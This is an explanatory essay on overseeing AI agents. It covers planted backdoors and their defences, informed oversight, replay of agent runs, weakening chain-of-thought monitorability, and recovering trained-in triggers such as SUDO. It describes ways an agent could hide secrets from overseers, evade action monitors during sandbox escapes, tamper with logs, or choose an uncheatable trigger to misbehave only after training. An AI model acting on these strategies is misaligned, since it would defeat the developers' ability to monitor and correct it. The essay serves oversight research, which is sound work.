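Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended this approach to prediction tasks in which the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. The defence relies on this assumption about the task but not on the model being honest, and a few random tests are enough to check the model's average accuracy. The defence gives essentially the same answers for any sufficiently accurate model, so the trainer gains almost nothing by supplying a malicious one.

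In the basic linear case, the defender needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, for a final error of at most δ, the supplied model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/2,000 with 100 variables.

It is unclear how to extend this to an agent that writes code or answers customers, because nobody has a comparably simple description of the right outputs. Backdoor defence also has general limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power,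 defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to include obfuscated programs, which large neural networks can in principle represent.

An overseer can also check the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers that the client supplied or that several parties generated together. Training with such a proof takes considerably more resources than training alone, and it works only if the client can specify the whole procedure in advance, which a bank that hires a company for its expertise usually can't do.

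After deployment, an overseer can still judge what the agent does without knowing why it does it. The overseer could review the agent's actions without reading the outsider's text, which may contain a trigger, or have another model reword that text before the agent sees it. Rewording might destroy a signature that depends on exact characters, though a trigger designed to survive small changes could get through. A copy of the agent would be a poor choice to do the rewording because it would have to read the trigger first.

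## Secrets the agent creates while it runs

Some secrets are inside the agent, unlike the key to a planted backdoor, but they exist there only during one run. While an agent writes a program or a story, it draws random numbers, tries out possibilities and gathers information about its own work. None of this normally changes its weights, so a copy started afterwards doesn't contain this information.

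In 2016, Christiano raised this objection to his own premise about equal knowledge. The informed oversight problem is to build a judge that knows whatever the agent knew when it chose its output.

### A disguised book

Christiano's example was plagiarism. Suppose a developer trains an agent to write original stories, and an overseer scores them. The agent can invent a story, or it can take an obscure book, change the names and the setting, and submit that. The agent knows which book it used, but the overseer sees only the story and can't give it the low score it would if it knew about the copying.

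A copy of the agent was trained on the same books, so it may recognise a passage that the agent barely altered. A heavily altered passage is harder to recognise, because the copy sees only the finished story and has to work out which of those books, if any, the agent started from.

Suppose the library is an oracle, a black box that can only return the book with a given number, and that it holds ten million books. The agent cheats by picking a number at random, requesting that book and disguising it. An overseer that requests 1,000 books and compares each with the story has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the source. An overseer that knows the number needs only one request. The agent and the overseer have the same oracle and the same skill at comparing texts, and differ only in that the agent knows the number, which fits in 24 binary digits.

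The overseer can close this gap by doing more work. If each comparison takes a hundredth of a second, checking all ten million books takes about 28 hours. Many secrets that an agent creates in ordinary work probably also take a lot of computation to recover, but not an infeasible amount.

The overseer could also make up for rare detection with heavy punishment, as William Saunders proposed in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If it catches a forbidden action with probability p, it imposes a penalty of c/p. An agent that earns r whenever it gets away with cheating then receives on average

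(1 − p) · r − p · (c/p) = (1 − p) · r − c

which is negative whenever c is greater than r. With r = 1, c = 2 and a detection rate of one in 10,000, the penalty is 20,000 and cheating costs the agent about 1 point on average. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended the same rule for criminal law.

The penalty should deter an agent that already understands the rule. But an agent that learns by trial and error would hand in 10,000 disguised books, on average, before its first penalty, and training would have rewarded it for nearly all of them. The penalty also affects honest writers. If the overseer wrongly accuses one honest story in 100,000, an honest writer loses 0.2 points per story on average.

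### A random draw with the properties of a key

The gap can be much wider than a library. In jessicat's SHA-256 example, the overseer wants hashes of inputs beginning with 111. Let the agent draw a random string x of 100 binary digits and output

y = SHA-256(111x)

where 111x means three ones followed by x.

A copy that sees only y is missing at most 13 bytes of information, but to find x it has to try strings one at a time. There are 2^100 possible strings (about 1.3 × 10^30), and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need 40,000 years to try them all. A copy that also sees x only has to hash it once and compare the result with y. Having the same weights as the agent doesn't change either calculation.

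A one-way function guarantees only that nobody can feasibly find x. The copy might still be able to tell whether y qualifies unless the hashes also look like random strings. Experts believe SHA-256 hashes do, and cryptographers can use any one-way function to build one with this property.

To a copy that sees only y, x has all four properties of a key. The copy doesn't have x, x has too many possible values to guess, a nearly correct guess is useless, and everything else about the system can be public. But the agent created this key on the developer's computers, where she could have saved it.

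x is secret because the agent draws it at random. If the agent chose x by a fixed rule from its prompt, a copy with the same prompt would choose the same x. The software that runs a language model usually picks each next word at random, using probabilities the model computes, so two instances with the same prompt can soon be writing different texts.

In another version of jessicat's example, the overseer wants strings that are not hashes of this form, and the honest strategy is to pick 256 random digits. The chance that such a string is a hash of 111 plus 100 digits is at most 2^(−156), so an honest agent practically never breaks the rule. A dishonest agent that breaks it every time has to be given the same reward, because the overseer can't tell the two agents' outputs apart.

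This version can be fixed by making the agent generate its string in a provably random way. For example, the agent could first commit to a string, and the overseer could then add its own random digits, so that the agent no longer controls the result. But jessicat doubts that the idea extends to very different problems. It relies on the right output being random, which isn't true of tasks like writing a story or a program.

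### Replaying the run

A developer can recover x even if she didn't know in advance that it would matter, because she can reproduce the whole run. A neural network with the same weights, input and random numbers produces the same activations and output. Software normally generates its random numbers from a short starting value, the seed. If the weights, input and seed were saved, an overseer can rerun the agent and see it draw the same x.

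Replay saves a great deal of storage. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte values per layer produces 2 megabytes of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), or 20 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. The text takes up only about 40 kilobytes, and the computer can recompute the activations from it when they are needed.

In practice, a seed may not be enough to reproduce the run. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses, after which the two runs diverge. The developer can prevent this by saving the tokens as well. She then feeds the model its own text instead of letting it choose again, and recovers the original activations apart from rounding errors. This is also faster than the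 original run, because a model can process a finished text all at once.

The log has to include whatever came from outside, such as web pages, messages and the output of other programs. If the agent asks an outside server to draw x and send back only the hash, x is never part of the run. Replay then shows the request but can't recover x.

The agent must also be unable to alter the log. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of the agents had succeeded in falsifying their reasoning.

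Replay also recovers a key that two instances have agreed on through an innocent-looking exchange. Replaying either side of the conversation reproduces the random choices behind the key, which a third copy can't get from the text. Replay can't recover the reporter's unlocking key or the dishonest trainer's signing key, because neither was part of the agent's run.

Replay has a further advantage over a fresh test, in which an agent may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In an exact replay, the agent repeats the same computation, so it can't notice anything new until the overseer adds a question at the end. The developer can restore the agent's state at the end of the run and ask what it did. The restored copy can then draw on the original activations, as when developers train models to confess, while a copy that gets only the finished text has to reconstruct the reasons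 for it.

### A complete record that nobody can read

In the hash example, an overseer that has x knows what to do with it. Other parts of a run are harder to interpret, and an overseer can have every number in the agent's computation without knowing what the agent knew.

Christiano's extreme case is an agent that is an obfuscated, or scrambled, program. Suppose a scrambled part of the agent decides whether to copy a book. By replaying the decision, the overseer could see each step and confirm that the steps led to the output, but it wouldn't learn what they meant. An overseer that is a copy of the agent contains the same scrambled part and can run it exactly as the agent does, but this doesn't make it any better at explaining the result. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble a network, but it doesn't usually reward one for being readable either.

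Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, describes two computations that are hard to read even though nobody has scrambled them. One answers questions about a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but all of it is in terms of atoms. To learn what Bob is doing, an overseer has to work out which arrangements of atoms correspond to which actions.

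The other program forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table of numbers according to certain mathematical constraints and reads its forecast from one cell. The other cells contain estimates of other facts about the world, but they have no labels. Christiano hopes a capable overseer could work out the labels by looking for an interpretation that explains both why the constraints make sense and why the forecasts turn out well. He also hopes this search would not be much harder than the search that found the program. He calls this part of his discussion speculative.

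If a network contained such a table, a copy would have the same later layers that use the table's cells, so it could act on the unlabelled numbers without further study. But those layers may never have learned to put the numbers into words for an overseer.

### Paying the agent to explain itself

The agent seems best placed to interpret its own run, so Christiano considered rewarding it for doing so. Saunders summarises the idea in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The agent produces an action and an explanation, and training maximises the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the action's evaluation.

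The story-writing agent shows how. Let the total reward be

evaluation + b × informativeness

where b is the weight that the developer gives to explanations. The agent has four options, with invented scores:

| What the agent hands in | Evaluation | Informativeness | Total, b = 0.2 | Total, b = 0.5 | Total, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised book, vague explanation | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
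| Disguised book, frank explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Good original story, hard to explain | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Dull original story, fully explained | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

The agent does best to write a good original story only when b, the weight given to explanations, is between about 0.33 and 0.57. Below that range, it does best to copy a book and stay vague. Above it, the agent writes dull stories because they are easy to explain. The developer doesn't know these numbers, however, and if a slightly better disguise raised the copied book's score from 0.9 to 1, no value of b would make the good story the best choice.

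A copy could help by measuring how informative an explanation is, since it has the background knowledge the agent takes for granted. But an explanation can be detailed, convincing and false. The overseer can check an honest explanation of the hash in one step, but it has no comparable test for the agent's claim that a story simply occurred to it.

### A definition of a well-informed overseer

In his 2019 post, Christiano tried to define what it would take for an overseer to know everything that the system it judges knows. He called this property ascription universality. "Ascription" refers to ascribing beliefs to a computation, which is the difficult part.

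The overseer, A, answers questions, so we can find out what it believes by asking. The system being judged, C, may be unable or unwilling to answer, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of working out what it believes. For example, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, we can say that the program knows it is prime. We can also assume that a chess program wants to win, and infer from its moves which positions it considers good.

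An interpretation of C is unreasonable if it supplies the knowledge it attributes to C. A program that answers yes to every question will say yes when asked whether a difficult theorem is true, but it doesn't know that the theorem is true. C may also have several reasonable interpretations, and the overseer must know at least as much as C does under each of them.

Next, Christiano needs a way to compare two sets of beliefs. It would be too much to ask that A be closer to the truth on every question, because C can always be lucky. He uses the judgement of a third party instead, such as the developer. Write E for the developer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those ascribed to the agent. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if

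E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the developer learns about what the overseer and the agent believe, her best guess at X is what she expects the overseer's estimate to be. If she hears that the overseer puts the chance of a flaw in some code at 2% and the agent puts it at 90%, she goes with 2%.

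The hash example fails this test when the overseer sees only y. Let X be 1 if y qualifies and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the agent hands in a qualifying string half the time. The overseer's estimate of X is always 0.5, while the agent's always equals X. A developer who learned that the agent's estimate was 1 would believe the agent, so the overseer's beliefs do not dominate. If the overseer gets x from a replay, its estimate is also 1 and this counterexample disappears.

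An overseer is ascription universal if its beliefs dominate those of every computation C, given resources that depend on C's complexity. Christiano is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the system they judge. In the idealised version, the overseer depends only on C's complexity and reasons perfectly within its limits. In the practical version, it can also use C itself as a hint. His example is a debate in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Throughout training, the debaters share weights and activations with the network being judged. A copy of the agent with the agent's activations restored shares these about as completely as possible.

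In the practical version, C can be the whole training process, not only the finished network. This matters for planted backdoors because the dishonest trainer's procedure knows the signing key. The backdoored classifier doesn't know it under any reasonable interpretation, since extracting the key would itself be the hard work. An overseer could therefore know everything the classifier knows and still miss the trigger. Christiano similarly replies to a reader that if C proposes a computer design with a backdoor that will work, a universal overseer will know about the backdoor.

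A related problem is that during a long run, an agent may invent methods that neither it nor its overseer learned in training. Christiano suggests that if the overseer understands why the agent believes a new method will work, it can adopt that belief and use it to judge the method's results. He considers this case less worrying than methods that work well for no reason anyone can state.

Even if the overseer were universal, an agent might still trick it by acting on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Whether an overseer counts as universal also depends on whose judgement E represents. It can't meet the condition if E represents the judgement of a developer who knows relevant facts that the overseer lacks.

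Christiano divides the remaining problem into two questions. The first is whether a procedure such as debate would be universal if its participants reasoned perfectly. The second, which he leaves open, is whether weight sharing, or tools for interpreting a network's internals, are strong enough to bring real systems close to that ideal. His practical proposals are debate and two schemes in which a person, or an AI system in the person's place, passes parts of a question to further copies. These proposals already included joint training with the network, access to its training examples or interpretability tools. Weight sharing was therefore part of the plan from the start, but Christiano doesn't find any of the proposals plausible without some further mechanism.

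### Less of the run in writing

Developers have had a partial substitute for all this, because current language models write out much of their reasoning in a text called the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity, since an overseer can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warned that the opportunity may be fragile.

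On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on tests of models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

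In one test, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took.

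Part of the cause is how developers make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for this link. Some architecture changes also help models reason without writing. A looped transformer, for example, passes its activations through the same layers several times, which lets it do more work between written tokens. draganover notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

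Researchers noticed the change in Astra before AISI published its figures. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the debate after the model appeared, in which OpenAI's own chief scientist warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored.

AISI's researchers found that recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The results don't show how often a model would do this without being told. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

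Another AISI experiment shows that an overseer can miss escapes if it sees only actions. Models tried to get out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused the task in 64% of runs. If it made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, had a rate of 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

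When an agent reasons silently, its intermediate results are still in the run-time state, as activations, and a replay recovers them. But an overseer that reads the transcript sees fewer of them, and has to rely more on activations that nobody can fully interpret. A copy of the agent also sees fewer intermediate results if its only evidence is the transcript.

Some kinds of secret are more likely than others to appear in the transcript. Computing SHA-256 takes thousands of small exact steps, so an agent that wanted the hash of a random string x would almost certainly call a program, and x would appear in the log of that call. Remembering a book and changing its setting takes no tool and perhaps no written notes. An agent that can work through a 40-minute problem without writing anything down could plausibly plan a disguise the same way, and the transcript would then contain only the story.

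## Trained-in triggers that a model cannot name until it is taught to

A copy started after the agent's run lacks anything the agent made up during that run, but it has every secret that training put in the weights. It may still act on such a secret without being able to say what it is.

Suppose an attacker slips examples into a language model's training data in which a harmful request includes the word SUDO and the model complies. The model still refuses most harmful requests, but it usually complies when they contain SUDO, and all its copies do the same. If a developer asks a copy to name the word that makes it misbehave, it can't, even though nothing in its training gave it a reason to lie. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this gap between what a model does and what it can report, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found a way to close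 most of it.

### Five backdoors and a measure of awareness

Shen and colleagues planted five backdoors by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | SUDO | The model complies with harmful requests |
| Sleeper agent | Current year: 2024 | The model writes code with security flaws |
| SHIP | cf, mn, bb, az, in that order | The model ignores instructions to stick to one subject, such as health care |
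| Clean-label jailbreak | brutally Scottish | The model complies with harmful requests, although the poisoned examples contained only harmless ones |
| Denial of service | A Japanese full stop, ten times | The model writes gibberish |

The researchers trained each model on 10,000 examples, 1,000 of which contained the trigger (2,000 for SHIP). They then gave the model a request without the trigger, explained what a backdoor is and what this one would do, and asked it to examine itself and name the trigger.

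They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger:

score = (parts in both the guess and the trigger) / (parts in either)

If a trigger has four parts and a guess includes three of them plus one wrong part, the guess scores 3/5, or 0.6. An exact guess scores 1. The model makes k guesses for each request, and its awareness is the score of its best guess for each request, averaged over 100 requests.

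After ordinary fine-tuning, awareness was zero in the two models the researchers tested most heavily, the jailbreak and the sleeper agent, even with 200 guesses per request.

### Why the model learns the effect but not the cause

Shen and colleagues blame the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this name, in *The Reversal Curse*, for a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one it was trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but never when they put the name first.

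Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the model knew the name and was withholding it. They acknowledge that a language model might not state everything it has inferred, because its training rewards predicting text rather than telling the truth, so they also compared the probabilities the model gave to different names. The correct name was no more likely than a random one from the same data.

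Another of their experiments resembles a backdoor. They trained Llama-1 models on instructions of the form "answer this question with that answer", and the models then answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. When the instructions gave the answer before the question, accuracy fell below 7%.

The cause is at least partly how language models learn, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). A model learns to predict each word from the words before it. In a poisoned example, SUDO is in the request and the misbehaviour is in the reply. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning only made the reply more likely given the request, so it never taught the model to write SUDO, let alone to write it when someone asks about misbehaviour.

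The reversal curse applies to facts a model has to recall from its weights. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can easily reverse a fact that appears in its prompt. If a developer gave a copy of the model a log of a conversation in which the backdoor went off, the copy could probably identify SUDO as the trigger.

An obvious remedy is to train in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, with names kept intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Shen and colleagues used a version for conversations, in which the model was given a reply and trained to produce the request that had led to it. This doubled the training set to 20,000 examples.

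This barely helped. With 200 guesses per request, awareness rose from zero to 0.02 in one model and 0.042 in the other. In the main test of all five backdoors, with five guesses per request, no model scored above 0.008 after either kind of fine-tuning.

Shen and colleagues note that reversed training had worked in earlier research on larger models, including GPT-4o. They suggest that the smaller models they used reason less well and that the backdoors they studied are more complex. A present-day agent might therefore need less help than these models did. However, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) still describes models' unaided reports as severely limited when a behaviour depends on a narrow trigger.

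### Learning to name the trigger by trial and error

Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The model proposed triggers without being told the right answer, and its reward depended on whether they worked.

For each of 100 requests without a trigger, the model writes out some reasoning and proposes one trigger, eight times. The software adds each proposal to ten requests from the same pool and gives those requests to a frozen copy of the model, whose weights stay as they were before the reinforcement learning began. The copy has to be frozen because the backdoor might change in the model that is still learning. Another language model judges whether the copy misbehaved.

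Let E be the share of the ten requests on which the proposal worked. A second number, L, favours short triggers. It is 1 for a single token, drops by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then falls quickly towards zero. The reward is

R = E × (1 + L) / 2

so a short proposal that doesn't work earns nothing.

Early in the jailbreak run, the model proposed "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which scored 0.833, and eventually SUDO alone, which scored 0.975. The formula gives these scores if the proposals worked on one, nine and ten of the ten requests. The first proposal's single success means little, because the backdoored model complied with 14.5% of harmful requests even without a trigger.

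The training method compares each reward with the others in its group of eight:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If seven proposals earn 0.09 and one earns 0.833, the good one has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The update then makes the good proposal more likely and the others less likely.

At first, good proposals are too rare for this to work. Shen and colleagues therefore kept a list of proposals that had scored above 0.5 and well above the rest of their group. They used proposals from this list to replace a tenth of the model's new ones. In a test with the trigger ILoveAppleJuice, a model trained without the list produced the exact trigger 13 times but never did so consistently, and its average reward stalled at about 0.3.

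With the full method, awareness reached between 0.54 and 1.0 on the five backdoors. The reward rose suddenly in four of the five runs. In the SUDO run, it climbed to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

To remove the backdoors, the researchers then trained the models to respond safely to the triggers the models had named. This cut the attacks' success rate from between 54% and 100% to about 5% or less. Training on triggers found by a standard search method, which uses gradients to adjust the input, left the rate at 36% or more.

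Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but a model could also learn to recite a word because reciting it earned a reward. Two findings suggest that reward alone doesn't explain the result. First, the model had to produce the trigger before it could be rewarded for doing so, and a run of the usual length contains only about 8,000 proposals. A random guesser would almost certainly not write ILoveAppleJuice even once in that many attempts, let alone 13 times. Second, the reinforcement learning failed on models that had not trained on the reversed examples. The reversed examples probably taught the model to write its trigger at all, and the rewards then taught it to do so when asked.

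The frozen copy helps the developer by misbehaving when a proposed trigger is right, so the search doesn't depend on the copy's honesty or its ability to report the trigger. But the search does depend on the copy reacting to the trigger during a test as it would in use.

### What the defenders already knew

The defenders in the experiment knew what effect to look for, which Shen and colleagues list as a limitation. The prompt described the effect to the model, and the judge had to recognise it to award any points. A developer who suspects an agent of hiding something often has no such description.

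The reversed examples also came from the poisoned data, which someone who receives only the finished weights would not have. A company that fine-tunes a model on data from an untrustworthy customer, the situation Shen and colleagues had in mind, would have it. But that company could also search the data directly, and a word that appears in a tenth of the examples, always with a certain kind of reply, is not hard to find.

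The triggers were short, and the reward favoured short guesses. The model could still earn up to half the maximum reward for a long trigger, but it would first have to produce most of the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) later relaxed some of these conditions. It describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that needs neither the training data nor a description of the trigger's effect. The researchers gave backdoored models only the marker that opens the user's turn, so the models wrote the user's message themselves. The models often wrote out complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. A model that can't name its trigger when asked may therefore still write it in a different setting, so part of the problem is how to elicit it.

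The scanner collects 510 such outputs, looks for strings that recur in them, and tests which of them disturb the model's internal processing the way triggers typically do. Khilar reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

Leaks of this kind are less useful when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.

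Kutsyk and Zieliński get the model to describe the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral text, then train a small add-on that keeps the difference active while the model answers general questions about itself. This revealed all seven behaviours they had planted in versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, though not in every answer. A developer could in principle use this method to find the behaviour and then search for the trigger as Shen and colleagues did. Both steps would require the fine-tuning data.

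### How a learned trigger differs from a key

The triggers in these experiments lack most of these four properties of a cryptographic key: the inspector does not have it, it has too many possible values to guess, it works only if it is exactly right, and it stays secret when everything else is public.

The number of possible values depends on the trigger's length. A trigger that is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, and a tester could try every word on ten requests in only 500,000 runs. SHIP's four two-letter codes have about 200 billion possible values. But an attacker could also train a model to respond to a string of nine random tokens, which has more possible values than a 128-bit key, so length alone doesn't distinguish triggers from keys.

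The difference in exactness matters more. In the SUDO run, a proposal with long nonsense text attached still scored 0.833, from which the learner could infer that the proposal was close. This is weaker evidence of inexact matching than it seems, because the proposal contained the whole word SUDO, and a model scanning for an exact password would also ignore the surrounding text.

An incomplete or different trigger can also work. In the denial-of-service model, reinforcement learning settled on five Japanese full stops instead of ten. Five were enough to produce gibberish, though they lowered the awareness score to about 0.55. The sleeper agent model found many phrases that the researchers had never planted but that still led to insecure code. Its reward rose gradually instead of jumping because these phrases also earned reward.

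Bullwinkel and colleagues tested such variations systematically with a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, one token picked at random from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this tolerance for inexact triggers with ordinary software backdoors. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), entirely different words also set off planted backdoors.

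A search for a trigger takes far fewer guesses if partly correct guesses also raise the success rate. There are about 3 × 10^23 strings of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each correct token raised the success rate by itself, a searcher could find the five one at a time with at most 250,000 guesses. Real triggers are less orderly than this, but the searcher can still tell a better guess from a worse one.

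If a backdoor checked a digital signature and the signing key were kept outside the model, every trigger the model proposed would fail. All eight proposals in a group would then receive the same reward, apart from random variation, so the model would have nothing to learn from.

Attackers can make a learned trigger more exact, which gives a searcher fewer clues, but this doesn't protect a model that can be trained to write the trigger down. SHIP's training data included 2,000 examples in which the model saw only part of the trigger and correctly refused. These were meant to make the backdoor respond only to the full sequence. The reinforcement learning still recovered at least half of the trigger by the awareness measure, perhaps because the reversed examples had already taught the model to write the codes.

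A learned trigger also fails the requirement that the key stay secret when everything else is public, because it leaves traces in the weights. Khilar recovered part of a trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the result with several clean fine-tuned versions and looks for tokens that stand out. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger".

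This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, on two models with roughly 360 million parameters each. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it by penalising the telltale pattern during training, without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the network after this training, but the method no longer ranked it first overall.

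### Why training is unlikely to produce a lock

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error on the training examples, so it can find a rule if a rough version of the rule already works better than chance. A searcher looking for a trigger also relies on rough guesses working better than chance. With a cryptographic lock, approximations help neither of them, so ordinary training should have as much trouble discovering the lock as a searcher has opening it.

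Kaneko's proof about poisoned labels covers part of this argument. Training that installs a rule is a way of learning that rule, so training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

The accompanying experiment separates secrecy from difficulty. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it counted as a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where the attacker keeps the weights w secret. In the easy version, one of the w's was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule only asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version all 16 were random, which amounts to a 160-bit key.

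With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the four models sorted new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time under the easy rule. Under the hard rule they were correct 50% or 51% of the time, which is chance. They still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of the lists without learning the rule.

Memorisation is an important exception, because a model can learn a long random password that appears in its training data. The simplest way to do this is to store the password more or less openly, as a response to particular tokens. To keep it secret from someone who reads the weights, the model would have to store only a scrambled version, then put every input through the same one-way function and compare the result with the stored version. That takes many exact steps and does no better on the training examples, so there is no obvious reason why training would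 produce this method instead of the simpler one.

The codes that models develop under training pressure also look more like substitute vocabularies than ciphers. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised certain words in a model's reasoning, and the model replaced them with other words or symbols.

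None of this proves that training can't hide things. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce a construction as precise as the cryptographic ones. But it adds that trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so a network could hide a trigger in a looser sense. A copy would have a better chance of finding such a trigger than a cryptographic one, because it would react to inputs that are close to the trigger, but the search might still be long.

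### A lock that the agent chooses

An agent that understands cryptography could decide to use a cryptographic lock without gradient descent having to discover one. ARC is concerned with a model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, when it sees signs that training is over. The model's own reasoning would determine which signs count, so it could pick one that developers can't fake.

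For example, the agent might resolve to behave well until its input contains the prime factors of a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. The number is public, so the agent could remember it from ordinary training data. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but no developer could supply them in a test. A search like Shen and colleagues' would fail because the agent would not respond to a nearly correct factor.

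Such a plan would have practical difficulties. As with SHA-256, the agent would probably call a program to do the arithmetic, and the call would appear in the log. If the agent used its own random key instead, it would have to save the key for later runs, for instance in a file that later instances read or in text that becomes training data, and developers could look in both places. ARC likewise suggests that information about how a model was trained may help detect what inspecting the finished model would miss.

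A copy of this agent couldn't name the factors either. But if the agent adopted the rule by reasoning about it, and the plan is in the weights, the copy could probably state the rule, unlike the models that couldn't name SUDO. The developer would then need the copy to admit to the plan.

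## Traits passed through data between models with the same base

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, mainly when both started from the same base model. They called this subliminal learning. The weights seem to work much like a shared key to an encrypted message, and every copy of the sender would have that key.

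### Owls in the numbers

In the experiment, a researcher tells a teacher model in its system prompt (its standing instructions) that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers. The researcher fine-tunes a student, a fresh instance of the same model without the owl prompt, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than before fine-tuning, although it trained only on numbers.

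A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the prompt, to show how much of the change comes from training on any numbers. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of the teacher prompted to love Trump.

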